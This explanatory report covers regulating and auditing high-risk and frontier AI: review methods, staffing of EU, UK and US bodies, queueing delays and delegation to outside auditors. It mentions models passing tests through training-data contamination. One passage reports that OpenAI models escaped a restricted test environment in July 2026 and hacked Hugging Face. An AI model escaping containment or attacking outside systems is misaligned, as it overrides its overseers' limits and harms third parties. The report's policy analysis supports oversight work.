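# Overloaded AI regulators and the use of outside reviewers

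## What does it mean to review a high-risk AI system?

To review an AI system is to check it, or the company behind it, against a set of criteria. Regulators, the public bodies with legal power to set, check or enforce rules on AI, carry out some reviews. Providers, the companies and other bodies that develop AI systems and put them on the market, review their own products. Outside auditors are neither providers nor regulators, and several recent laws and proposals would have them do more of the reviews.

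*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the US non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, warns that people often use "audit", "evaluation", "impact assessment" and "assurance" interchangeably. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) offers more exact definitions. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true. Evaluation measures or describes the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. An audit is a systematic examination, by a qualified party, of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, and can involve both verification and evaluation.

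### What makes a system high-risk

A high-risk AI system is one that a law subjects to stricter checks because its failure could seriously harm health, safety or rights. The EU's AI Act applies the label to AI in products that already need an outside safety check, such as some medical devices, and to AI with a purpose on a list of sensitive uses. The provider may sell a high-risk system after showing that it meets the Act's requirements.

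CV-screening software is on the list of high-risk systems. When an employer receives several hundred applications for a job, the software compares each CV with the job description, or with records of earlier hires, and returns a score, a ranking or a "top 5". The recruiter may read only the CVs near the top. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) justify the strict treatment of such tools on the grounds that recruitment is the main way into the labour market and that employers have far more power and information than applicants. The European Commission's *Employment* page also warns that AI systems in recruitment may perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination.

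A hiring tool remains high-risk even if the recruiter can overrule its ranking, because the European Commission looks at a system's purpose, which human involvement does not change. Software that only converts CVs into a standard file format may fall outside the high-risk class, because it prepares the applications without evaluating them. The rules for the listed uses apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026.

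Frontier models are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time, such as the leading models in OpenAI's GPT series. Their risk is harder to define because the same model can draft a letter, write software or answer a medical question. US state laws define frontier models by the computing power used to train them, whereas Brundage and colleagues include any model whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. They want auditors to cover deliberate misuse (for cyberattacks, say), unintended behaviour, theft of the model or of user data, and social effects such as addiction. The AI Act deals with general-purpose models in a separate chapter, so a frontier model is not in itself a "high-risk AI system" under the Act, though a CV-screening tool built on one can be.

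### The steps of a review

A full review includes every step from choosing the criteria to enforcing a decision. Only some of these steps require legal power, and anyone with the right skills can do the rest.

| Step | With the CV tool | What the step needs |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the criteria | Fix how large a gap between men's and women's scores counts as a failure | Skill to draft them, legal power to make them binding |
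| Gaining access | Obtain the software, the test reports and the training data | Legal power, or the provider's consent |
| Collecting evidence | Run test CVs, read files, interview staff | Skill |
| Judging the evidence | Work out whether a measured gap is real and exceeds the limit | Skill |
| Deciding | Approve the tool, refuse it or attach conditions | Legal power, if the decision controls sale |
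| Enforcing | Order a correction, fine the provider or take the tool off the market | Legal power |

An auditor who runs the tests first and picks the pass mark afterwards can justify almost any result. Bogen advises evaluators to define the range of acceptable results, or the threshold that would cause concern, before they test. In the EU, the detailed criteria should come from harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows them is legally presumed to comply. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament briefing, only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. Until the others appear, auditors who review a CV tool have to use their own judgement to turn general legal duties into measurable tests, and two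 competent auditors may well choose different tests.

A regulator with inspection powers can demand access to a system, but for reviewers without legal power, getting access is often the hardest step. Companies are unlikely to open their systems fully to auditors, according to the newsletter article *Auditing AI*, because they would give up trade secrets, lose a competitive advantage and invite scrutiny of their practices. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) found that academic and civil-society auditors depend on whatever access a company volunteers, which is sometimes only documents.

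The two middle steps are technical work, which a statistician in a private firm can do just as well as a civil servant can. For example, if the tool gives women lower scores in a trial of forty invented CVs, the auditor has to ask whether chance could explain the gap and whether the CVs resemble the applications that real employers receive.

Deciding is different, because a decision that keeps a product off the market binds people who never agreed to it. A law can delegate that power to an outside body. The EU does this with notified bodies, which are organisations that a member state designates to check certain products before sale. Enforcement mostly stays with the state. An auditor can withhold approval or publish a critical report, and customers may then refuse to buy the product, but the auditor cannot order it off the market. *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, a statement of purpose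 by Apollo Research, which audits advanced models, concedes that auditors' recommendations need regulatory authority behind them to improve safety.

### Four ways of collecting evidence

Reading the provider's documents is the easiest way to collect evidence. A reviewer could learn from a CV tool's technical file that the training data came from one firm's past hiring decisions, or that nobody tested the tool on applicants with disabilities. But the reviewer could not tell from the file whether the test reports are accurate, or whether the software on sale is the version they describe.

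With black-box access, an auditor can submit inputs to a system and observe the outputs but cannot look inside. This lets the auditor test the system without having to trust the file. For the CV tool, an auditor might write pairs of applications that differ only in the first name, or only in a year's gap for parental leave, submit both and compare the scores. Hartmann and colleagues trace this method, the "audit study", to government economists who wanted to detect racial discrimination in housing. It can expose unequal treatment that the provider never noticed or never reported, but it reveals little about the cause and catches only what the auditor thought to vary. If the tool marks down people from one district because few earlier hires lived there, a test that changes only names will miss it.

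Internal access helps with that problem. With white-box access, an auditor can inspect the system's inner workings, and with grey-box access, only part of them. An auditor with the model and its training data could trace the low scores to the district, see why the pattern arose and check that the tested version matches the product on sale. For frontier models, Brundage and colleagues write that auditors can also use privileged access to test the model with its safety filters off, or to repeat a sample of the company's own tests and confirm that staff ran them as described. Even with this access, the auditor of a CV tool would not learn how recruiters behave once they have the ranking, for instance whether they read past the first page.

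A reviewer can also examine how the company is run. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of the EU's code for general-purpose AI, gives an idea of what to look for. Developers who follow the code must allocate responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, give the people in those roles enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy attitude to risk. At the CV company, a reviewer might discover that applicants' complaints never reach anyone with the authority to change the software, or that sales staff can release an update before the testers finish. But examining how the company is run might not reveal that the current version scores women lower.

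An auditor can apply a sound method to the wrong thing. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when people take a correct finding about one part as a finding about the whole. A provider may submit its least problematic CV tool for review while a large retailer uses a customised version with different settings. An update can make last month's result obsolete. A frontier developer may protect its public product well but store the model itself carelessly, so that a thief could run it without any of the safeguards the auditor approved.

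Narrow criteria cause a similar failure. A specific test with a fixed limit gives a clear pass or fail, which helps enforcement, but Bogen cautions against pursuing that precision at the expense of broader inquiry into harms that nobody has listed yet. For example, New York City passed a law in 2021 that mandates audits of AI hiring tools, but its scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, according to *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, a September 2026 article from the Center for Democracy & Technology.

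Because "audited" can mean so many things, Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit of a frontier developer carry a level from 1 to 4:

- Level 1 takes a few weeks to a few months and covers a single system, mostly through black-box access.
- Level 2 takes months at least and adds grey-box access, internal records and interviews with staff across the company.
- Level 3 is an engagement of several years with white-box access and authority to examine any area of concern.
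- Level 4 would verify the company's conduct continuously, in enough depth to detect active deception.

A January 2026 assessment judged Levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. The lower levels can catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch fraud, so a scheme that relies on them may miss companies that are hiding something.

### Who reviews, and when

Hartmann and colleagues classify audits by the reviewer's relationship to the developer. In a first-party audit, an organisation reviews its own system. In a second-party audit, a contractor such as a consulting firm reviews it under an agreement with the developer. A third-party audit is done by someone who has no contract with the developer, such as a university group, a journalist or a regulator. Brundage and colleagues, however, use "third-party" for independent private auditors even when the company under review pays them, and they call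 for disclosure of financial ties and research into other ways of paying auditors. A provider's statement that "a third party reviewed our CV tool" can therefore refer to an unpaid critic or to a firm that hopes to be hired again. The critic is freer to publish unfavourable findings but typically has little access to the model and its data. The firm usually has more access, but it also has a financial reason to keep the developer as a client.

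What a reviewer can learn depends on when the review happens. A review before release can stop a faulty CV-screening tool before it rejects anyone, but the reviewer has only test data and the provider's forecasts of how the tool will be used. Use by actual applicants and recruiters after release provides much better evidence, though some of it comes only after the fault has denied people jobs. The EU's conformity assessment, the procedure that shows whether a product meets legal requirements, takes place before sale, but one check is not enough. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model, its surrounding software or its users' behaviour can make an accurate conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They recommend new reviews after major changes, as well as automatic monitoring.

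Someone also has to judge the auditors. Accreditation is an authority's formal finding that an auditor is competent and independent enough for a given kind of review, though an accredited auditor can still get a particular review wrong. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026), written by staff of Germany's accreditation body, describes the EU's general system for products. Private bodies check whether products conform to the rules, and a single public accreditation body in each country assesses and monitors the private bodies. In an audit of the CV provider, the reviewer checks whether the software treats applicants as the law requires. An accreditation assessor checks whether the audit firm has qualified staff, sound methods and no stake in the result, and doesn't need to open the software.

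### The central problem

Suppose employers in one country can choose among 200 CV-screening tools, and the regulator has enough staff for ten full reviews a year. If the regulator does every review itself, 190 tools will still be unreviewed after a year, either in use or waiting for permission to launch. If outside auditors take over, every tool can have a report within the year, but for most of them the regulator will know only what an auditor was able to see and willing to report. An auditor who lacks access, skill or the willingness to disappoint a client may give a false pass, which is approval of a system that does not meet the requirements. A false pass can be worse than no review, because employers will trust an approved tool more than an unexamined one. Apollo Research lists false confidence among the risks of its own field, and the Center for Democracy & Technology warns that a badly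 designed system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than the people their products affect.

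## Can public bodies review every high-risk AI system?

The example of 200 CV tools and ten reviews a year used invented numbers. Estimates of the share of AI systems that are high-risk range from 5% to more than half, depending on who classifies them and how. The staff and budget figures for public bodies are more certain, and they are small. About 40 people work in the EU unit that checks the most capable AI models, and the American centre that tests new models has a budget of $10 million a year.

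### How many systems would need a review

In its 2021 impact assessment for the proposed AI Act, the European Commission assumed that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. It needed a figure to estimate costs, and there was no register of AI systems to count from.

appliedAI, a Munich initiative that helps companies adopt AI, tried a more direct method in 2023. Its staff took 106 AI systems that companies use in functions such as hiring, customer service and accounting, and classified each one under the draft Act. They placed 18% in the high-risk class and 42% outside it. For the remaining 40% they could not tell, so the true share in the sample lay somewhere between 18% and 58%. The sample was not random, and the percentages don't carry over to the whole market. But the unclear cases matter for planning. A regulator can't predict its workload if specialists who read the law closely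 can't classify two systems out of five.

Many of the unclear cases concerned AI in products, where classification depends on whether the software is a "safety component". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, narrowed that term. Software now counts only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. A program that stops a saw when a hand comes near the blade would still count, while one that only makes the saw run more efficiently no longer would. This should reduce the number of reviews, but it also gives providers some influence over the classification because they determine the intended purpose.

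Systems outside the high-risk class can also create work for regulators. A provider may conclude that its tool poses no significant risk, even though the tool's purpose is on the Act's list. The provider must then document that assessment and register the tool in an EU database. National authorities can ask to see these assessments, so they have to decide which ones to request and then read them.

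The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised. The list had passed 1,200 devices by July 2025, and the agency authorised more than 200 a year in 2023 and 2024. Most of the devices took a shorter route to market, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. So a public body can handle hundreds of AI products a year, but the FDA has a large staff and does not examine most of the products from scratch.

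A count of products understates the work, because software changes after approval. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, unless the provider planned the change in advance and documented it in the first assessment. The FDA can similarly approve a maker's plan for future changes along with the device. The number of repeat reviews therefore depends on what counts as substantial. The 200 CV tools would need 100 repeat reviews a year if each changed substantially every two years, but 2,400 if each was retrained monthly and every retraining counted.

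The figures show the workload of a public body that reviewed every system itself, which no EU law requires. Most providers of CV tools and other listed systems may assess their own systems. Notified bodies, which are in short supply, assess many of the AI systems in products.

### Staff and budgets

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Around the end of 2024 it had about 85 staff, according to Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament. Only about 30 of them worked on implementing the Act, and Voss wanted more than 200. Euronews (2025) reported 100 full-time positions in May 2025 and a plan for 140 by the end of the year.

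The European Commission's AI Office had more than 140 staff when its enforcement powers were about to begin, but that total is a poor guide to how many people can examine a model. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, took the figure from a parliamentary reply by Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, who said that more than 40 worked in the AI safety unit. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave a slightly lower number for the unit. The rest of the Office includes lawyers, economists and administrative assistants, according to the Commission, and one of its units promotes excellence in AI and robotics.

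ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported at the end of July that the Office was adding 38 people. That number matches an estimate in the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal that led to the 2026 amendments. The Commission calculated that the Office's new duties would take 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom could move from other work, leaving 38 to hire. If these are the same posts, the hiring covers the new duties without adding staff for the existing ones.

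Under the amendments, the AI Office supervises an AI system if the company that developed it, or another company in the same group, also developed the general-purpose model it uses. The Office also supervises AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. If OpenAI sold a CV tool built on a GPT model, for example, the AI Office would supervise it, with some exceptions. A national authority would supervise a similar tool built on the same model by an unrelated software firm.

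In recital 29 of the amending regulation, lawmakers wrote that the Commission "should allocate adequate human, financial and technical resources to the AI Office" so that it can enforce the Act effectively and within reasonable timeframes. They also asked for enough permanent staff with technical expertise. A recital explains a law's purpose but does not create an enforceable duty by itself, and this one does not change the EU's budget procedure or specify a staff number or a sum of money. Eight think tanks and dozens of experts have since called on the Commission in an open letter to raise the enforcement team to 160 people by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech news item.

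National authorities, which will supervise most CV tools, have had a slow start. The Commission listed delays in designating them among its reasons for changing the Act, and lawmakers wrote in recital 2 that late national preparations had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The Commission also said that moving some supervision to Brussels would relieve national budgets. The move would transfer the work without reducing it, so any saving depends on one central team being more efficient than 27 national ones.

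Britain built up expertise faster than the EU. Its AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced models, had about 250 employees in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. It started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's initial €46.5 million. But the Institute has no AI law to enforce. Taylor (2026) reports in *The UK's AI Security Institute* that the Institute's position has become more delicate as calls for regulation grow louder.

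The American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A new director lost the job within days of starting in April 2026, and the replacement resigned a few months later. The centre has also stopped publishing its research. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. Some observers think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money, while critics fear political influence over its findings.

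| Body | Staff | Money | Legal power to demand model access |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | More than 140, about 40 of them in the AI safety unit; 38 more announced in July 2026 | €46.5 million at the start | Yes, for general-purpose models, since August 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute | About 250, about 90 of them technical (August 2025) | £100 million at the start; about $80 million a year, judging by the comparison with CAISSI | No |
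| US CAISSI | A small division without a permanent leader | $10 million a year | No |

### Skill, computing power and access

Extra posts help only if a regulator can fill them with people who understand the systems. Transformer reported in 2025 that the AI Office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000. Technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million. Hiring took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. The requirement that staff be EU citizens and pressure to balance nationalities shrink the pool further. The posts of safety-unit head and lead scientific adviser were vacant at the time, although the deadline for the adviser's post had passed the previous December. At least two people left the AI Office for the British institute that year.

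The British institute competes better for staff because it can pay above normal civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. It still can't match the companies, but its growth suggests that hiring rules account for part of the EU's shortage of skilled staff. Governments can change those rules more easily than they can change market salaries for AI researchers.

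*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes, eight of them American, and found that agencies that examine complex products themselves need mostly technical staff, while agencies that mainly oversee private auditors can employ more generalists. Specialists make up more than 70% of the FDA's auditing teams, for example. The paper also compared average pay for typical jobs in each industry to gauge how scarce the skills are. Deep-learning engineers earned $150,000 to $182,000 in two salary databases, and financial reporting accountants earned $85,000 to $95,000. An AI regulator therefore has to recruit in a more expensive market than most regulators do.

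Computing power is a separate constraint, mainly for frontier models. Scoring ten thousand invented CVs costs little. Testing an AI agent costs more because the agent may work on a task for hours, and each task has to be repeated because the agent may behave differently each time. If a test has 1,000 tasks and each is run ten times at $20 a run, one round of testing for one model costs $200,000. A centre with $10 million a year could pay for 50 rounds, but that would leave nothing for staff.

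The developer could supply the computing power for free, but if it hosts the tests, it may be able to see them. Stein and colleagues warn that testers must keep their test sets out of a model's training data. A model trained on the questions can pass without having the property the test is meant to measure.

Access improved in Europe in 2026. Since 2 August the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request access to frontier models, and companies that refuse can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover. In extreme cases the Commission can restrict a model's availability in the EU, as the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, explained in Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's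 first requests for information*. These powers also create work, since each request can bring in a large file that a qualified person has to read and check.

The AI Office's powers have a gap before a model is released. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It was unclear whether the AI Office could act, because the AI Act generally exempts testing before release, according to a New York Times analysis summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). More staff would not have settled that question. In the United States, access still depends on companies' goodwill. In September 2026, President Trump asked companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and the administration has not explained how it will monitor the results.

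### Why queues grow before capacity runs out

A regulator with capacity for 100 reviews a year can develop a queue even if fewer than 100 applications arrive, because applications don't arrive evenly. Three may come in one week and none in the next. Staff can't use the empty week to review applications that don't exist yet, so a queue forms when the next bunch arrives.

The simplest model in queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows how large the effect is. The average time from application to completed review, in years, is

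1 / (capacity − arrivals)

where capacity and arrivals are both numbers of reviews per year. For a regulator with a capacity of 100:

| Applications a year | Average time to completion |
|---|---|
| 50 | about 1 week |
| 80 | 2.6 weeks |
| 90 | about 5 weeks |
| 95 | about 10 weeks |
| 99 | 1 year |
| More than 100 | no stable average; the queue keeps growing |

The review itself takes about half a week on average in every row, and the rest is waiting. Going from 80 to 95 applications a year adds less than a fifth to the workload but makes the average total time four times as long. Above 100 applications a year, the backlog grows for as long as applications exceed the regulator's capacity. At 110, it grows by ten cases a year.

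The formula applies when one team reviews one case at a time, in order of arrival, and no applicant withdraws. Applications must arrive independently at a constant average rate, and review times must vary widely around a constant average (specifically, they must follow an exponential distribution). The system must also have run long enough for the average delay to become steady. If every review instead took exactly the same time, the wait before a review began would be half as long. If ten teams each finished ten reviews a year, a review would take more than five weeks even for an applicant who did not have to wait. In both cases, the delay still rises steeply as applications approach capacity.

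The least realistic assumption for AI is that applications arrive independently. A legal deadline, such as the one on 2 December 2027 for the AI Act's listed uses, gives many providers a reason to apply at once. Suppose a country required public reviews, 200 providers applied in the same week, and 80 new applications followed each year. If the regulator could review 100 applications a year, the backlog would shrink by only 20 a year and take ten years to clear. With 95 new applications a year, it would take 40 years.

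For the same reason, a small increase in capacity can shorten waits considerably when a review team is close to its limit. With 95 applications a year, raising capacity from 100 to 105 cuts the average wait from about ten weeks to about five. Stein and colleagues advise public bodies to keep some spare capacity for surges or maintain a pool of accredited experts they can call in. Spare capacity is hard to defend in a budget. A team that can review 100 applications a year but receives only 80 is idle a fifth of the time. A finance ministry may well want to cut those posts, even though they keep the average wait under three weeks.

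### How many staff would be enough

Stein and colleagues used two methods to estimate how many people a public body would need to audit advanced AI, their term for frontier models. They concluded that a jurisdiction as large as the US or the EU could need hundreds of auditing staff if the risks stay high and a few companies dominate the market.

The top-down method starts from existing US agencies. For each industry, Stein and colleagues divided the number of public employees who work on audits by the industry's revenue. They then applied the ratio to an American advanced-AI industry with revenue of $25 billion.

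| Industry and agency | Auditing staff | Staff per $1 billion of revenue | Staff for a $25 billion AI industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit ratings (Securities and Exchange Commission) | 30 | 0.2 | Under 30 |
| Medical devices (FDA) | 1,207 | 6.5 | 100–200 |
| Aviation (Federal Aviation Administration) | 1,822 | 28.9 | 600–900 |
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants (Nuclear Regulatory Commission) | 36 | 66.7 | 1,250–2,000 |

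These counts are rough estimates. To get the aviation figure, Stein and colleagues assumed that a division of 5,140 people splits its time equally among three areas of work. The nuclear ratio is high mainly because 36 people is a large number for a market as small as nuclear plant cybersecurity, which is worth about half a billion dollars. Revenue is also a weak measure of how much auditing an industry needs, as Stein and colleagues acknowledge. If AI revenue rose to $100 billion, applying the ratios for devices and nuclear cybersecurity would give about 650 to 6,700 people, even if the number of models stayed the same.

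The low figures for industries in which private firms do the auditing can also understate how many people it takes to oversee those firms. For company accounts, Stein and colleagues counted just two public employees, both at the Securities and Exchange Commission. They left out the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a separate body overseen by the Commission that inspects audit firms and employs hundreds of people.

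Stein and colleagues made a bottom-up estimate, based on the individual tests, of the labour needed to audit one model or major update within the next one to three years if the risks proved high. Standard benchmark tests would take one to three people a week. Four other kinds of work would each take 10 to 100 people for a month: long sessions in which weapons experts probe the model, tests of dangerous autonomous behaviour, experiments on how people interact with the model, and studies of its wider social effects. Together, these four would take 3 to 33 person-years. A body that examined ten models or major updates a year would therefore need roughly 33 to 333 people for these four kinds of work, though they are unlikely to all fall at the same end of their ranges.

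Both methods give wide ranges, and Stein and colleagues call their figures a first, simplistic estimate. The figures date from early 2024, and better automated tests may have reduced the labour since then. Even so, the lowest top-down range for an agency that does its own audits, 100 to 200 people, is at least two and a half times the size of the AI Office's safety unit. The British institute, with about 250 staff, is within the range the two methods suggest, although only about 90 of those staff were technical.

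These numbers apply to a handful of developers, so they don't show how many officials it would take to review thousands of CV tools, credit-scoring programs and exam-marking systems. Each review may take one person only a few weeks, but there are far more systems, and reviewers couldn't concentrate on a small group of companies. Stein and colleagues expect a public body to need private auditors when there are many audits to do.

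### Is overload avoidable?

Governments have built large technical regulators before. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission employed well over 2,000 people in 2024, and the FDA's device centre had 1,887 staff in figures Stein and colleagues used. Legislatures chose to fund these agencies and could fund AI regulators too. In that sense the present shortage is a political decision, especially for frontier models, where a few hundred good staff could probably examine every major release.

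Public bodies can fund reviews by charging fees. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates, and the European Medicines Agency gets most of its income from fees. Unlike a fixed budget, income from a fee for each review rises with the number of applications, so it can pay for more reviewers before a long queue builds up. Stein and colleagues recommend a mix of public money and industry fees. But fees can't shorten a hiring process of several months, lift a civil service pay cap or supply specialists who have not yet been trained. They are also a heavier burden for a small CV-software company than for a frontier developer, and a regulator that depends on fees may become reluctant to upset the companies that pay them.

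Another option is to review fewer systems and choose them well. AI Founders expects the AI Office's small team to work this way for now, acting selectively and mainly on complaints. A regulator could examine CV tools that large employers use, or tools that have drawn complaints, and leave the rest alone unless something goes wrong. This keeps the number of full reviews below capacity, so the queue stays short, but its success depends on whether the regulator can tell which systems have problems.

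*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with factory inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat, where many plants ignored strict pollution limits. The researchers worked with the state's environmental regulator and randomly assigned plants to a treatment or control group. The regulator inspected the control plants as usual. In the treatment group it roughly doubled the rate of inspection, but had to allocate the extra visits at random instead of choosing the plants itself. The treated plants became only slightly more likely to comply, which suggests that a lack of inspections was not the main problem.

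Duflo and colleagues attributed the weak result to poor targeting. When inspectors chose where to go, they tended to visit plants they suspected of heavy pollution. Random visits found fewer extreme violations because they included plants of every kind, from clean ones to heavy polluters. The regulator mostly reserved its costly penalties, such as ordering a plant to close, for extreme violations. A moderate offender could therefore receive more visits without facing a much greater risk of serious punishment, so it had little reason to spend money on cleaner equipment.

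Duflo and colleagues fitted a mathematical model of the regulator's choices to the experimental data to separate the effect of extra inspections from the effect of assigning them at random. In the model, half of the plants get less than one inspection a year, while the plants the regulator expects to be dirtiest may get ten. Inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The randomised comparison shows directly that the extra visits achieved little, but the threefold figure is less certain because it also depends on the model's assumptions about how inspectors and plants behave.

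Doubling an AI regulator's staff may therefore achieve little if the new reviewers simply work through a list of products, or if a bad finding has no serious consequence. Thirty reviews of randomly chosen CV tools might do no more good than ten reviews of well-chosen ones. The inspectors in Gujarat had an advantage over AI regulators, because they had dealt with the same plants for years and could often see smoke or dirty water. Even so, Duflo and colleagues found that the Gujarat regulator had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would have reduced emissions.

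Complaints to a regulator of CV-screening tools will miss much of the harm, because a rejected applicant usually can't tell whether a person or a program turned the application down, let alone whether the program treats women or older people worse. Employees of AI companies are better placed to know, and the EU has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers among them. The EU database of AI systems could also help, but the 2026 amendments reduced what providers must enter for tools they judge not to be high-risk. A regulator could also reserve a few reviews each year for tools picked at random. Most of those reviews would find no serious fault, but they would show how often tools that nobody complains about are faulty.

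## How can a regulator hand reviews to outside bodies?

Governments have used outside reviewers in aviation, finance and product safety for decades. In some schemes the reviewer's approval is enough to put a product on sale, while in others the reviewer only writes a report and an official decides what to do about it.

### The regulator–intermediary–target model

People usually think of regulation as a relationship between two parties, a regulator that makes rules and a firm that has to follow them. Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal (2017), in *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries*, add a third. In their model, a regulator (R) influences a target (T) through an intermediary (I):

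R → I → T

An intermediary is anyone who works with the regulator, directly or indirectly, to change what the target does. For a CV tool, the regulator could be the national authority, the intermediary an audit firm and the target the provider. The chain can be longer, because an accreditation body that checks the audit firm is also an intermediary.

A regulator uses outside bodies to get what it lacks or could get only at a higher cost. One example is skill, because an audit firm can spread the cost of a good statistician over many clients with similar tools. Delegation can also save time, since several firms can work in parallel when providers all apply before the same deadline. In most schemes the reviewed company pays, so the number of reviews doesn't depend on the public budget.

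A regulator that hands a review to an outside body gives up its direct view of the firm. Suppose an auditor finds that a CV-screening tool scores women slightly lower than men, but within the legal limit, and hears from an engineer that the next update will use different training data. The auditor may report only the scores, because the contract covered nothing else. An official at the same meeting could have asked to see the update. Over time, officials who no longer examine software themselves can also become worse at telling careful reports from careless ones.

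Intermediaries can also pass useful information back to the regulator. An auditor who has reviewed fifty CV tools knows which rules providers misunderstand and can suggest better ones. But Abbott and colleagues point out that intermediaries have their own interests. Inspection firms, for example, prefer checking documents to visiting sites because it costs less, and they encourage regulators to write rules they can check on paper.

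Abbott and colleagues define capture as one party's domination of another. An intermediary, such as an auditor, creates new opportunities for it. A provider can pressure an auditor by threatening to hire a competitor. Auditors can gain power over a regulator that depends on their expertise. A regulator can also dominate its auditors and use them to appear active. But a provider that wants to escape scrutiny may have to win over both the regulator and the auditor, which is harder if the two also watch each other.

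### Accredited assessors

The EU uses accredited assessors for many products, including some that contain AI. A provider chooses an assessor that the state has designated for its kind of product and pays the assessor to examine the product. If the assessor issues a certificate, the provider can sell the product without separate approval from the regulator, although the regulator can later order it off the market if it is unsafe.

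This saves the regulator a lot of work because it takes no part in most individual cases, but the quality of the decisions then depends on the supply of good assessors. In *Informing Possible Futures for the use of Third-Party Audits in AI Regulations*, a background paper for a Canadian workshop, Faveri and Auld (2023) warn governments not to take that supply for granted. They recommend checks on the training of individual auditors as well as on the organisations that employ them.

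A certificate covers only the criteria used in the review. In 2013 the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed 1,134 workers. The inspection company TÜV India had audited it against a business code of conduct that did not cover the building's structure. Faveri and Auld explain that this is why the auditor's legal liability was never settled. If a CV tool's certificate covered only data security, rejected applicants would be in a similar position.

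### Company employees who act for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft companies approve some of their own work. A government audit, *FAA Oversight of ODA Final Report* (2015), explains that FAA staff cannot oversee every part of an industry with more than 200,000 aircraft and 1,600 approved manufacturers. One manufacturer approved about 90% of the design decisions for its own aircraft.

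The scheme is called Organization Designation Authorization, and the FAA created it in 2005. An FAA team authorises a company to carry out particular functions and oversees the work. The company sets up a separate unit of employees to do it, and trains and pays them. But when they make delegated decisions, they answer to the FAA, according to *Organization Designation Authorization*, a guide by the law firm Adams and Reese. The FAA keeps some decisions for itself. For example, a unit with powers over production can confirm that an aircraft matches its approved design, but it can't issue the company's original production certificate.

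Employees who work on a product every day know it better than any outside auditor. They have full access and don't need months to learn how the system works. But they depend on the company whose work they judge for pay and promotion. They also typically communicate with the FAA through another company employee, as Adams and Reese note, so the regulator may hear about a disagreement late or not at all. Congress tightened the selection of these employees after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. Since 2022, the FAA has had to approve each new unit member at companies that design aircraft or engines, under the U.S. Code's *Approval of organization designation authorization unit members*.

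The FAA still wants to rely more on companies. NATA's *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025) reports that a November 2025 order will eventually replace many individually appointed examiners with authorised organisations, because organisations take the agency less effort to manage. The equivalent at a CV-software company would be a tester on the payroll, authorised by the state to approve each update. That person could approve a monthly update within hours, but would not be an outside auditor in the usual sense.

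### Yearly compliance auditors

Under another arrangement, a company must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it follows the law, much as listed companies hire accountants to check their books. Illinois will require this of large frontier developers from January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor reports whether the developer has complied and recommends improvements. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted report and sends them to state officials, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

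The auditor doesn't approve models, so the regulator no longer has to collect evidence but still has to read the audit reports and enforce the rules. Publishing the reports may help, since journalists, customers and researchers can notice a bad result that an overworked official has missed, unless the developer has redacted it.

### Section 166 reviews

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can use private reviewers without giving up the final decision. Section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 allows it to order a report on a financial firm, at the firm's expense, from a "skilled person" such as an accountant, lawyer, actuary or technology specialist.

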